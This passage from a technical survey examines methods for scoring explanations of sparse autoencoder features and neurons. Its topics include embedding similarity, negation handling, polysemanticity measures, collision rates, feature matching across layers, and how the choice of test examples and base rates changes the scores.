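Another disadvantage of using explanations as queries is that they describe texts without resembling them. *Description-Based Text Similarity* (Ravfogel, Pyatkin et al., 2023) gives the example query "an architect designing a building". A good result would be a sentence about Frank Lloyd Wright designing Fallingwater, but standard encoders tend to rank a general sentence about what architects do for their clients higher.

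They trained a pair of encoders, one for descriptions and one for sentences, on Wikipedia sentences for which GPT-3 had written valid and misleading descriptions. They then ran 201 queries over 9.55 million other sentences. Crowdworkers judged that an average of 3.89 of the top five results fitted the query, compared with 1.61 to 2.2 for the standard encoders. A model like this seems better suited to the embedding score than a general-purpose one. It might not help with the "plus" feature, because the training descriptions covered what sentences say and not their grammar. The trained model also made mistakes, such as returning French novels that were not debuts when the query was for the debut novel of a French author.

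Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that cosine similarity can be arbitrary for some linear models. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0, but multiplying the first coordinate of each by 3 raises it to 0.8. If the model makes its predictions by taking dot products with a second set of vectors, dividing the first coordinate of those vectors by 3 leaves every prediction unchanged, so the training data give no reason to prefer 0 to 0.8.

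Most text-embedding models are less affected by this because their training objective uses cosine similarity directly. Their similarity scores still depend on the training pairs and the encoder's geometry. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a check for whether cosine similarity is reliable for a given encoder. In an anisotropic encoder, the vectors point in a narrow range of directions, so even unrelated texts look similar. The AUROC avoids part of this problem because raising all the similarities equally does not change the ranking.

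### Negation, shared words and newer models

Explanations sometimes need to exclude things, as in "'stop' as a verb, but not as a noun", and embedding models have often handled negation poorly. In *Reproducing NevIR*, van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) tested them on pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, such as "The box is locked" and "The box is unlocked". Each pair comes with two queries, one for each document, and a model succeeds only if it ranks the right document first for both. Random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. A model that ignores the negation does worse, because it ranks the same document first for both queries and always fails.

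| Model | How it compares query and document | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| gte-Qwen2-7B | separate vectors | 19.0% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | separate vectors | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B | separate vectors | 39.0% |
| jina-reranker-v2 | reads both together | 65.2% |
| o3-mini | reads both together | 77.3% |

The Jina model has 278 million parameters, far fewer than GritLM, so size is not the main reason for the difference. Processing the two texts together seems to help a lot, and the language model also does this in detection scoring.

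Some of the trouble with negation comes from shared words. Reversing a sentence's meaning usually changes a word or two, while paraphrasing it changes most of them. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found a cosine similarity of 0.96 between an instruction to withhold a study drug and the same instruction with "administer" in place of "withhold". *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.96 between two versions of a long sentence about grants, one with "may" and one with "may very well". Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98.

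Frias then built a fairer test, in which the reversals and the paraphrases shared about as many words with the original. The best two of nine encoder set-ups told them apart with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90, while others performed close to chance. The test had only ten pairs of each kind per task, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they are evidence against the idea that embeddings cannot represent negation. They also suggest that the choice of encoder matters more than the comparison of models with 400 million and 7 billion parameters implied. The effect of shared words probably makes the embedding score favour explanations that quote typical activating words over equally accurate ones that describe them in general terms.

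The newest models have reduced these problems but not removed them. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-Embedding-8B and the 12-billion-parameter KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3 in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. Each test item had a sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shared many words with the sentence but meant something else. A model passed if the sentence and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. Both models were nearly perfect when the distractor was about a different person or place, but they still did poorly when only an attribute or a relation changed, for example from open pizza boxes to closed ones, or from a motorcycle parked inside a building to one parked outside. Many features depend on distinctions about this fine.

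Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, show that the number of dimensions in an embedding restricts which sets of documents any query can return as its top results, so larger vectors would help. They built a dataset of very simple queries around this limit, and the best models of the time failed on it. The limit should hardly affect the score of a single feature, because with 200 test texts and at least 200 dimensions, some query vector almost always ranks the activating texts above all the others. But the explanation's vector may be far from that query vector. The limit would matter more for searching one large collection of texts with the explanations of a whole dictionary of features.

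### Using the score for fast screening

Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score where possible, and do not present the embedding score as a replacement for the others. They suggest using scores that need little compute, such as this one, to roughly separate good explanations from bad ones, so that researchers can refine the bad ones, and to iterate quickly on explanations.

Suppose someone screens explanations by keeping only the half with the higher embedding scores. Across the 800 explanations, embedding scores had Pearson correlations of 0.70 with detection, 0.42 with fuzzing and 0.30 with simulation. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, these correlations imply that the screen would discard about 13% of the explanations in the top quarter on detection, 28% of the top quarter on fuzzing and 35% of the top quarter on simulation. Discarding half at random would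 lose 50% in each case. The screen therefore works fairly well for finding explanations that pick out the right passages, but badly for finding those that pick out the right tokens. Rescoring the rejected half with fuzzing would recover many of the discarded explanations but lose much of the saving.

Quick iteration is riskier, because the embedding score can be higher for the worse method. Paulo and colleagues compared explanations written from only the strongest activating examples with explanations written from examples across the whole range of activation strengths. The strongest-only explanations had the highest median embedding score, at 0.70 against 0.66 to 0.68. They scored lowest on fuzzing (0.73 against 0.76 to 0.77) and detection (0.72 against 0.74). The differences are small, but someone tuning the pipeline on the embedding score alone would have chosen the sampling method that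 did worst on the other two scores.

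## Comparing explanations with one another by embedding distance

Researchers also judge whether two explanations mean the same thing by embedding both and computing their cosine similarity. This takes about as little compute as the embedding score, but it leaves out the activating texts, so it does not test whether either explanation fits its feature.

Suppose one feature fires on drug doses, such as "50 mg twice daily", and another fires on waiting times in emergency rooms, such as "seen after six hours". Two explainers describe both features. The similarities are invented:

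| Explainer | Dose feature | Waiting-time feature | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | "numbers in medical texts" | "medical terms and quantities" | 0.85 |
| Precise | "drug doses in milligrams" | "waiting times in emergency rooms" | 0.35 |

Both rows describe the same features, with the same decoder vectors and activating texts. A reader might take the features for near-duplicates after seeing only the vague explanations, but would think they had little in common after seeing only the precise ones. Here the precise explanations are better, because a scorer using the vague explanation of the dose feature would also accept texts about waiting times. The similarity alone does not show which explanations are better. If the precise explainer had swapped the two explanations, both would be wrong and their similarity would still be 0.35.

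### Grading labels against a reference

Researchers studying image models used text similarity to grade neuron labels before SAEs became common. Someone who already has a correct description of a neuron can grade a generated label by its similarity to that description.

In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) used the class names of an image classifier as reference labels. Each neuron in the classifier's last layer stands for one class, so the class name, such as "sea lion", is the correct label by design. They scored each generated label $\ell$ against the class name $c$ with $\cos(E(\ell), E(c))$, where $E$ is a text encoder, and averaged the scores over all the neurons in the layer.

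They compared three methods. Network Dissection chooses a label from a fixed set of concepts that people have marked in images. MILAN, from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), writes a free description. CLIP-Dissect, their own method, chooses the candidate word that best matches the images on which the neuron fires. They computed the grades with two encoders, the text half of CLIP (a model trained to match images with captions) and a general sentence encoder called mpnet:

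| Method | CLIP | mpnet |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.693 | 0.295 |
| MILAN | 0.708 | 0.279 |
| CLIP-Dissect, 20,000 common English words | 0.790 | 0.526 |
| CLIP-Dissect, class names as candidates | 0.990 | 0.975 |

CLIP-Dissect gets the best grades with both the CLIP and mpnet encoders, but whether Network Dissection or MILAN does better depends on the encoder. The encoders' scales also differ widely, so a grade of 0.7 would be poor with CLIP but good with mpnet.

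The last two rows use the same method on the same neurons, with different lists of candidate labels. The scores of 0.99 and 0.97 are higher partly because choosing among far fewer labels is easier, and partly because a list of single words does not contain "sea lion", so even the best available word would lose points.

Similarity can also make a large difference in accuracy look small. In a second test, on a scene-recognition network, Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect chose from the same list of concepts. Among the 267 neurons whose correct label was on the list, CLIP-Dissect found the exact label for 58% and Network Dissection for 44%. Their average similarities were much closer, at 0.91 and 0.89 with CLIP, and 0.70 and 0.67 with mpnet. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports two labelling rules that tie on mpnet similarity, at 0.45, although one finds the exact class name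 slightly more often. A near miss such as "seal" for "sea lion" deserves some credit, but an average similarity does not show whether a method makes many near misses or a few bad mistakes.

Neurons in earlier layers have no class name, so the MILAN team collected reference descriptions from people. For each of about 20,000 units in seven vision models, three crowdworkers saw the 15 images that activated the unit most strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and described what the regions had in common. The team trained MILAN on some of these descriptions and tested it on others.

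They graded it with BERTScore, which compares two texts word by word instead of turning each into a single vector. An encoder gives every token a vector that depends on its context. With $g_i$ for the token vectors of the generated label and $r_j$ for those of the reference,

$$P = \frac{1}{|g|}\sum_i \max_j \cos(g_i, r_j), \qquad R = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_j \max_i \cos(g_i, r_j), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

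$P$ is low if the label contains words with no counterpart in the reference, and $R$ is low if the label misses words in the reference. Many implementations rescale the result so that unrelated sentences score about 0.

On one network that was not in its training data, MILAN scored 0.38, Network Dissection 0.24, and Compositional Explanations 0.01. Compositional Explanations produces logical combinations of concepts, which don't resemble a crowdworker's phrase even when they are correct, whereas MILAN was trained on descriptions by the same pool of workers. A fairer comparison is with a simpler version of MILAN that was trained on the same descriptions and so shares their style. MILAN outscored it by 0.01 to 0.08 on the four networks tested. *DeViL* (2023) reports average scores over 13 experiments of 0.362 for MILAN, 0.381 for a captioning model called ClipCap, and 0.382 for its own method.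 It argues that small differences in BERTScore can still indicate a reliable ranking, and other language metrics did separate ClipCap and DeViL more clearly.

The crowdworkers who wrote the references saw only the 15 strongest images for each unit, so a label can match a reference perfectly and still be wrong about everything else that activates the unit. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* calls the comparison a sanity check, not direct evidence of reliability. Features in language models rarely have references, so most work on them compares generated explanations with one another.

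### Five descriptions of one feature

A one-sentence description can hide that a feature has several unrelated meanings. The PRISM method, from *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), generates five descriptions of each neuron or SAE feature and uses their similarity to measure how varied its meanings are.

PRISM first collects 1,000 excerpts of up to 512 tokens from the top 1% of the feature's activations. A text-embedding model turns each excerpt into a vector, and k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, sorts the vectors into five groups. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro then reads the 20 most strongly activating excerpts from each group and describes what they have in common. Finally, the same embedding model embeds the five descriptions, giving $e_1$ to $e_5$, and PRISM averages the similarities of all ten pairs:

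$$S = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

A low average similarity between a feature's descriptions suggests that it has many meanings (polysemanticity), and a high one suggests a single meaning. OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

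The algorithm always makes five groups, however many meanings the feature has. Suppose two descriptions of the same meaning have a similarity of 0.8, and two descriptions of different meanings have a similarity of 0.3. A feature with one meaning then scores 0.80 and a feature with five scores 0.30. The score of a feature with two meanings depends on how many groups cover each meaning. If the groups divide three to two, four of the ten pairs share a meaning and the average is 0.50. If they divide four to one, six pairs share a meaning and the average is 0.60. The score therefore doesn't count meanings, and a feature with ten could score the same as one with five. The PRISM team chose five groups to balance readability against coverage, and left the effect of other numbers to future work.

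PRISM gives every feature five descriptions, on the grounds that a feature with a single meaning will get five similar ones. That may not hold for features that respond to a word or a grammatical pattern. For the "plus" feature from the last section, k-means would probably sort the texts by topic, into building costs, baking and comics. PRISM also instructs Gemini to consider the context of the highlighted tokens, so the descriptions might mention construction, recipes and publishing. A feature for one word would then seem to have several meanings.

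Using one embedding model for both steps makes this worse, because the model separates the texts by the differences it is most sensitive to and then measures the distance between the resulting descriptions on the same scale. The opposite mistake is also possible if a feature has two grammatical meanings that occur across all topics, because every group will contain both and the five descriptions may be nearly identical. Judging the descriptions with a different embedding model would remove some of the dependence on one model, but most embedding models are similarly sensitive to topic.

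The embedding model also affects the level of such scores. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) studied a related score for image models, which averages the similarity between the images that activate a feature. Across encoders, the score rose with the average similarity between any two images, which was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.07 for DINOv3. PRISM uses the same embedding model throughout, so this does not undermine its comparisons between features, but a cut-off for "one meaning" would not carry over to another embedding model. Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no external encoder and measures how far the images that activate a feature also activate the same other features.

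The PRISM team ran two sanity checks on the descriptions themselves. For each description, Gemini wrote ten texts that fit it. The team ran these through the network along with 1,000 random texts and calculated an AUROC, here the chance that the neuron is more active on a text written to fit the description than on a random one. They then did the same for two kinds of deliberately bad descriptions. The results for neurons in GPT-2 XL were:

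| Descriptions | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| Written by PRISM for the neuron | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Written for random groups of unrelated texts | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Taken from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The bad descriptions score close to 0.5 in the last column but well above it in the middle column, because the best of five useless descriptions will often do well by luck. PRISM's 0.85 should therefore be compared with the bad descriptions' 0.65 in the middle column, and the difference of 0.20 is still substantial. OpenAI's single descriptions of the same neurons scored 0.64, about the same as PRISM's average of 0.65. PRISM's advantage thus comes from having five attempts, which helps readers only if they can tell which of the five to believe.

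These checks show that the descriptions contain real information about the neurons, but not that a neuron with dissimilar descriptions has many meanings. To test this, the team compared each feature's five descriptions with five taken at random from other features. Descriptions of the same feature were clearly more similar to each other than random ones were, except for the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where the difference was often small. The team concluded that Llama's descriptions are more diverse. But their average AUROC was only 0.52, so a typical description hardly predicted when its neuron was active, and five descriptions that are wrong in different ways would also be dissimilar.

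The SAE features for Gemma had the opposite result. Their descriptions were the most similar to one another, which PRISM treats as the clearest sign that a feature has a single meaning. But their average AUROC was 0.43, worse than guessing, so similar descriptions can still be inaccurate.

In a small human check, one of the paper's co-authors described the five groups for each of six features and rated how varied the meanings were. The ratings correlated strongly with PRISM's score, but six features is a very small sample, and the check could not reveal a bad grouping because the rater saw groups that k-means had already made.

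### When different features get similar explanations

An explainer that describes thousands of features as "technical terms" is not much help, even if each description is true. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures this problem by looking for collisions, which are pairs of features that point in different directions but have similar explanations.

They took 2,000 features from one dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B and calculated two similarities for every pair, one between the decoder vectors and one between the embedded explanations. The 10% of pairs with the least similar decoder vectors form the set $\mathcal{D}$ of distant pairs. With $t_{ij}$ for the explanation similarity of features $i$ and $j$, and $q_{90}$ for the value that only 10% of all pairs reach, the Feature Semantic Similarity Rate is

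$$\mathrm{FSSR} = \frac{|\{(i,j) \in \mathcal{D} : t_{ij} \ge q_{90}\}|}{|\mathcal{D}|}$$

It is the share of distant pairs whose explanations are among the most similar 10%. If explanation similarity were unrelated to vector similarity, 10% of the distant pairs would reach $q_{90}$, as in any other sample of pairs. The 2,000 features form 1,999,000 pairs, of which 199,900 are distant, so chance alone would produce about 19,990 collisions.

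He and colleagues compared the explanations of SAEExplainer, a language model that they trained for the task, with two sets from Neuronpedia. They also report the average explanation similarity of the distant pairs. The numbers of collisions follow from the rates:

| Explanations | FSSR | Collisions | Average similarity of distant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default, by GPT-4o-mini | 15.92% | 31,800 | 0.475 |
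| Neuronpedia, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.66% | 13,300 | 0.406 |
| SAEExplainer | 3.74% | 7,500 | 0.383 |

Different features have similar default explanations more often than expected by chance. Stock phrases may be one cause. For example, two features with distant vectors had the default explanations "Technical terms related to web development and design" and "Technical terms related to databases and software development". SAEExplainer described the first as HTML and CSS elements and the second as code for filling and migrating databases.

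Another possible cause is the definition of "distant". The model's activation vectors have 4,096 dimensions, and cosines between random directions there have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016. If decoder vectors were random, the least similar 10% of pairs would start at a cosine of about −0.02, which is almost a right angle. Cosines between real decoder vectors probably vary more, but many "distant" pairs may be hardly more distant than the average pair. The vectors in the most distant pairs point in opposite directions, and opposite features could well concern the same subject, in which case similar explanations would be correct.

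If more detailed wording lowered the similarity of every pair of explanations by the same amount, $q_{90}$ would fall by that amount too, and the rate would stay the same as long as each explainer has its own cut-off. The average similarity in the last column has no cut-off to adjust for wording, so some of its fall from 0.475 to 0.383 may come from wording alone. Comparing it with the average over all pairs would show how much.

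Specific details can also be false. If an explainer gave every feature a random specific phrase, the similarity between explanations would be unrelated to the vectors, and the rate would be about 10%. By this measure, random phrases would score better than Neuronpedia's default explanations. But they could not reach 6.66% or 3.74%. Rates that far below 10% mean that the explanations carry some information about the features' directions.

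SAEExplainer has an advantage here because it generates text directly from the feature's decoder vector, whereas Neuronpedia's explainers use activating texts. A language model tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so SAEExplainer's explanations should vary with the decoder vectors to some degree even if they are wrong. For example, an explainer that always described cooking features as chemistry and chemistry features as cooking could have a very low collision rate.

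Other tests suggest that much of the detail in SAEExplainer's explanations is true. He and colleagues had a language model write texts from each explanation and counted how many activated the feature to more than half its recorded maximum. For features from the same layer, the shares were 58% for SAEExplainer, 56% for Claude and 34% for the default explanations. Three people also used the explanations to pick the activating text out of a pair. They averaged 43.7 correct answers out of 50 with SAEExplainer, 40.7 with Claude and 31 with the default. The default explanations did worst on both tests, as they did on collision rate. But Claude's explanations did almost as well as SAEExplainer's on the first test despite having nearly twice the collision rate (6.66% against 3.74%), so the difference in collision rate probably exaggerates the difference in quality.

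### Explanations and decoder directions

He et al. use decoder vectors to judge explanations. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) instead use explanations to check whether the similarity of decoder vectors is a sensible measure of redundancy. A dictionary is redundant when it contains several features for one concept.

Researchers embedded the explanations of features from 136 SAEs and compared 95,206 pairs. The Spearman correlation between decoder similarity and explanation similarity was 0.42. Within individual SAEs, the correlation was positive in 130 of the 136, with a median of about 0.43, so a few unusual SAEs cannot explain the overall result. This consistency is better evidence than the tiny p-value for all the pairs together, which may overstate the strength of the evidence because pairs that share a feature are not independent.

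A correlation of 0.42 is moderate. If both similarities are roughly normally distributed, then for two randomly chosen pairs of features, the pair with the more similar decoder vectors also has the more similar explanations about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhang and Wang also binned the pairs by decoder similarity and found that the average explanation similarity rises steadily from bin to bin. Averaging hides the spread within each bin, so this rise does not mean that decoder similarity reliably predicts explanation similarity for individual pairs.

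The explainer probably accounts for some of the disagreement between explanations and decoder vectors. Zhang and Wang's main pipeline limits explanations to 15 words, which leaves little room for fine distinctions, and vague explanations make unrelated features look alike. But even perfect explanations should not agree fully with decoder vectors, because explanations describe when a feature fires, which depends on the encoder.

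Zhang and Wang describe two features from a dictionary for Pythia-160M. One fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose" and "'s". Their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but their encoder vectors have one of only 0.21. In a sample of text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. Adding either decoder vector to the network's activations had similar effects on its output, so the similarity of the decoders is real. "Words that introduce a noun" would be true of both features. If an explainer used it for both, the two explanations would have a similarity of 1, and someone who then treated the features as duplicates would be wrong about where they fire.

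Zhang and Wang found that, on average, 21.5% of feature pairs with closely aligned decoder vectors fire at largely separate places in the text. In the first version of their paper, from 2024, Paulo and colleagues also cite work showing that a significant share of explanations cannot distinguish a feature from very similar ones.

These results make it risky to use either decoder vector similarity or explanation similarity as the standard for the other. If the two differ for a pair of features, an explanation may be vague, or the features may fire in different places but have similar effects.

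### Matching features across dictionaries

The same 2024 version used explanations to compare separately trained SAEs. Paulo and colleagues had SAEs for different layers of Gemma 2 9B, each with about 16,000 features, and wanted to know whether neighbouring layers have very similar features. If they do, researchers could save money by training SAEs on only some of the layers.

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one has no particular relation to feature 12 in the next. Paulo and colleagues therefore had to match the features first, and they used the decoder vectors for this, not the explanations. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one matching $\pi$ that makes the total similarity as large as possible:

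$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_i d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}$$

Here $d_i$ and $d'_j$ are the decoder vectors of the two dictionaries. Only after the matching did they compare the embedded explanations, $e_i$ and $e'_j$, of the matched features:

$$A = \sum_i e_i \cdot e'_{\pi^*(i)}$$

If the embeddings have length 1, dividing $A$ by the number of matched pairs gives their average explanation similarity.

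The best total matching does not always pair a feature with its closest counterpart. Take two features in each dictionary, with these invented similarities:

| | Feature C | Feature D |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Feature B | 0.85 | 0.10 |

A is closest to C, but pairing them leaves B with D, for a total similarity of 1.00. The algorithm instead pairs A with D and B with C, for a total of 1.65. It must also pair features that have no real counterpart in the other layer, which lowers the average explanation similarity even if every explanation is accurate.

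Explanations of matched features were more similar between neighbouring layers of the residual stream than between neighbouring MLPs, the parts of each layer that compute new information and add it to the stream. This is expected, because the residual stream carries most of its contents from one layer to the next. Paulo and colleagues concluded that, with a limited budget, it may be better to train larger SAEs on fewer layers of the residual stream.

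Comparing the residual stream with the MLPs is more informative than either figure alone, because explanations by the same explainer resemble each other even when the features do not. For example, the distant pairs in He and colleagues' study still had average similarities of 0.38 to 0.48. Pairing explanations at random would show how much similarity to expect without a real match.

Paulo and colleagues also suggested using the comparison to check the explanation pipeline. If the "same" feature gets very different explanations in two neighbouring layers, the pipeline may be noisy. But the features may also have been matched incorrectly, or the feature may have changed between the layers, and explanation similarity cannot show which of these happened.

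Researchers can compare dictionaries of the same network more directly by running the same texts through both and counting how often two matched features fire on the same tokens, as Zhang and Wang did for "the" and the possessives. This needs no explainer or embedding model, and it would reveal features that have the same explanation but fire on different texts.

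## Choosing the examples that an explanation is tested on

To score an explanation, researchers choose two sets of texts. The explainer gets texts on which the feature fires, and the scorer judges other texts, usually a mix of activating and non-activating ones. Either choice can change the score a lot even when the feature stays the same.

The scorer's texts must not include any that the explainer was given, or an explanation could score well by repeating accidental details of those texts. Even when the two sets don't overlap, they can contain different kinds of text. For example, an explainer given only the texts that activate a feature most strongly has no information about those that activate it weakly, but the scorer may be tested on both.

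### The strongest examples or the whole range

When Paulo and colleagues compared explanations written from the strongest activations with explanations written from the whole range, two features of Gemma 2 9B, one from layer 8 and one from layer 32, gave opposite results:

| Feature | Examples the explainer read | What the explanation describes | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer | Strongest | Things that separate or protect | 0.80 | 0.74 |
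| Buffer | Whole range | Separation in space or time, but also "buff" and "Buffy" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Food | Strongest | Food, eating and leftovers | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food | Whole range | Words near prepositions, articles and signs of possession | 0.57 | 0.54 |

From the buffer feature's strongest activations, the explainer described a concept that covers physical, chemical and digital buffers. But the feature also fires on "buff" in the sense of an enthusiast and on the television character Buffy, and a scorer using the narrow explanation would reject those texts. For the food feature, the strongest examples had an obvious subject. That subject was hard to see in a sample from the whole range of activations, so the explainer described grammar that fits almost any English sentence.

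Paulo and colleagues chose these two features to illustrate the two mistakes. Across more than 500 features, the median detection scores given earlier differ by only 0.02, perhaps partly because large gains on some features offset large losses on others. The number of examples also made little difference, with median detection scores of 0.71 for 10 examples, 0.74 for 40 and 0.73 for 60.

Explanations are easy to produce, so one could be written from the strongest examples and another from the whole range for every feature, and the better one kept. For these two features, the average detection score would be 0.91, compared with 0.82 using only the strongest examples and 0.74 using only the whole range. The better explanation would have to be chosen on a separate set of texts, because one chosen on the test texts may have scored higher on them by chance.

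Explanations written from the strongest examples were better at rejecting non-activating texts but missed more of the activating ones, especially where the feature fired weakly. A test that used only strong activations would hide this weakness. In 2024, EleutherAI had also found that explanations of GPT-2 features did better when written from examples across the whole range of activations. It pointed out that scores should be higher when the explainer's examples and the test examples come from the same distribution, so part of this advantage comes from testing on the whole range.

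The right test depends on what the explanation is for. Weak activations often have little effect on the network, as with the Arabic-script feature described earlier. The explanation that scored 0.74 may therefore be better for someone who looks at the buffer feature only when it fires strongly, while someone who wants to know everything that activates it needs the explanation that mentions Buffy.

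### Random texts and rare features

Most of the features that Paulo and colleagues studied fire in less than 0.1% of the data, so a random non-activating text is very unlikely to resemble the texts that activate a given feature, which makes it easy to reject. For example, the earlier feature fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If one text in 1,000 contains "stop", a sample of 100 random texts has about a 90% chance of not containing the word, in which case the explanation "the word 'stop'" would lose no points for being too broad.

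Balanced test sets also hide false alarms, as in the earlier example of an explanation that wrongly picked out 900 texts in a million. The problem is worse for rarer features. Suppose a scorer correctly accepts 90% of activating texts and wrongly accepts 10% of non-activating ones. On a set with 100 of each, 90% of the texts it accepts activate the feature. In a sample of 100,000 ordinary texts, of which 100 (0.1%) activate the feature, it accepts 90 of those 100 but also 9,990 of the other 99,900. Only 90 of the 10,080 texts it accepts, or 0.9%, activate the feature.

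In general, if the feature fires on a share $p$ of texts, and the scorer accepts a share $h$ of the activating texts and a share $f$ of the others, the precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,h}{p\,h + (1-p)\,f}$$

With $h = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, this gives:

| Share of texts that activate the feature | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.09% |

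An explanation can get a perfect score on a small test and still have low precision. If the scorer rejects all 100 random texts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, the upper 95% confidence limit. For a feature that fires on 0.1% of texts, precision could then be as low as about 3%, even if the scorer finds every activating text. Showing that precision is at least 50% would take about 3,000 random texts with no false alarms.

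EleutherAI's *generating text using nl to simulate activations* describes an attempt to replace an SAE's encoder with a language model that reads the explanations and predicts which features are active. The SAE had 131,000 features, of which about 50 were active on a given token. For each text, Llama 3.1 8B judged all the active features and 1,000 random inactive ones. It identified 42% of the active features when the explanations were written from examples across the whole range of activation strengths, compared with 34% when they were written from the strongest examples. It correctly rejected about 90% of the inactive features.

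The whole-range explanations had an AUROC of 0.82 but an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of only 0.24. The model had roughly 21 hits and 100 false alarms per text, for a precision of 17%. Over the whole dictionary, it would have about 13,000 false alarms for the same 21 hits. Precision would fall below 0.2% and F1 below 0.01, but the AUROC would not change, because it does not depend on the number of inactive features.

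Raising the confidence threshold did not help much. When EleutherAI kept only about 50 predicted features per text, roughly the number that are active, usually none of those 50 was active. EleutherAI estimates that the model would have to reject at least 99.9% of inactive features for the method to produce coherent text.

### Non-activating texts that resemble the activating ones

Researchers can test an explanation on hard negatives, which are non-activating texts on which a bad explanation is likely to fail, instead of on thousands of random texts. In 2024, EleutherAI used the texts that most strongly activated a feature's ten nearest neighbours (the features with the most similar decoder vectors). With these as the negatives, the balanced accuracy of detection fell from above 80% to about chance. It rose again when the team used more distant neighbours.

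Some of that drop is an artefact. Similar features often fire on the same texts, and EleutherAI did not remove this overlap, so some of the "non-activating" texts did activate the feature. A scorer that correctly labelled those texts as activating lost points.

Shared texts probably don't explain the whole drop, though. Suppose the scorer accepts 70% of activating texts and 10% of random ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.80. If half of the neighbours' texts activate the feature and the scorer treats the other half like random texts, it accepts 40% of them, and the balanced accuracy is 0.65. For it to fall to 0.5, the scorer would have to accept 70% of the neighbours' texts. Either nearly all of them activate the feature, or the explanation also fits many texts that don't. Running the texts through the dictionary and testing the explanation only on those where the feature stays at zero would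 show which is true.

Scores are hard to compare across dictionaries when the hard negatives come from each feature's ten nearest neighbours. Features in a larger dictionary are likely to have closer neighbours, which would make the test harder than for a small one. Using the same set of hard negatives for both dictionaries would avoid this, but the negatives would fit each feature less closely.

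Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, look for hard negatives among sentences similar to the activating ones. They report that these sentences falsify explanations more effectively and expose biases in existing methods. In their view, automatic explanations tend to be too broad and to ignore features with several meanings. Their own explanations consist of separate components, which a tree-based search revises step by step.

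When an explanation is tested on non-activating texts that resemble an activating one, the kind of similarity determines which mistakes the test can catch. For the activating text "please don't stop now", a search for shared words might find "the bus stop was empty", which would count against the explanation "the word 'stop'". A search by topic might find "please keep going", which would count against "encouragement to continue" but not against "the word 'stop'". A wrong explanation would be less likely to pass a test that included both kinds of text.

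Researchers can also construct hard negatives. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that seemed to detect reasoning. They inserted tokens into texts and had a language model write counterexamples. Some of the resulting texts were versions of the strongest reasoning examples that suppressed the feature. The conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, concludes that in the settings studied, SAEs can favour simple patterns that occur alongside reasoning. For example, a feature that fires on "therefore" and "wait" would look like a reasoning feature if most of the texts with those words contained reasoning. Random negatives would seldom show that it responds to the words rather than the reasoning.

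### When a fitting text does not activate the feature

A text that fits the explanation may fail to activate the feature because the explanation is too broad or because the feature has a gap. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes one cause of such gaps, called feature absorption. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for mathematics and a more specific one for algebra. Both should fire on a text about algebra. In feature absorption, only the algebra feature fires, and it also encodes that the text is about mathematics.

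The sparsity penalty leads training to favour a mathematics feature that stays at zero on algebra texts. Suppose the network represents an algebra text as $m + a$ and other mathematical texts as $m$, where $m$ and $a$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. If the mathematics feature outputs $m$ and the algebra feature outputs $a$, both have to fire at strength 1 on the algebra text, for a total penalty of 2. If the algebra feature instead outputs a vector of length 1 in the direction of $m + a$, it can reconstruct the algebra text alone by firing at strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good in both cases, so training favours the one with the lower penalty.

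The usual tests would probably miss this gap. Every text that activates the mathematics feature is about mathematics, and hardly any random text is about algebra, so the explanation "mathematics" would score almost perfectly. But anyone using the feature to find mathematical texts would miss all the algebra.

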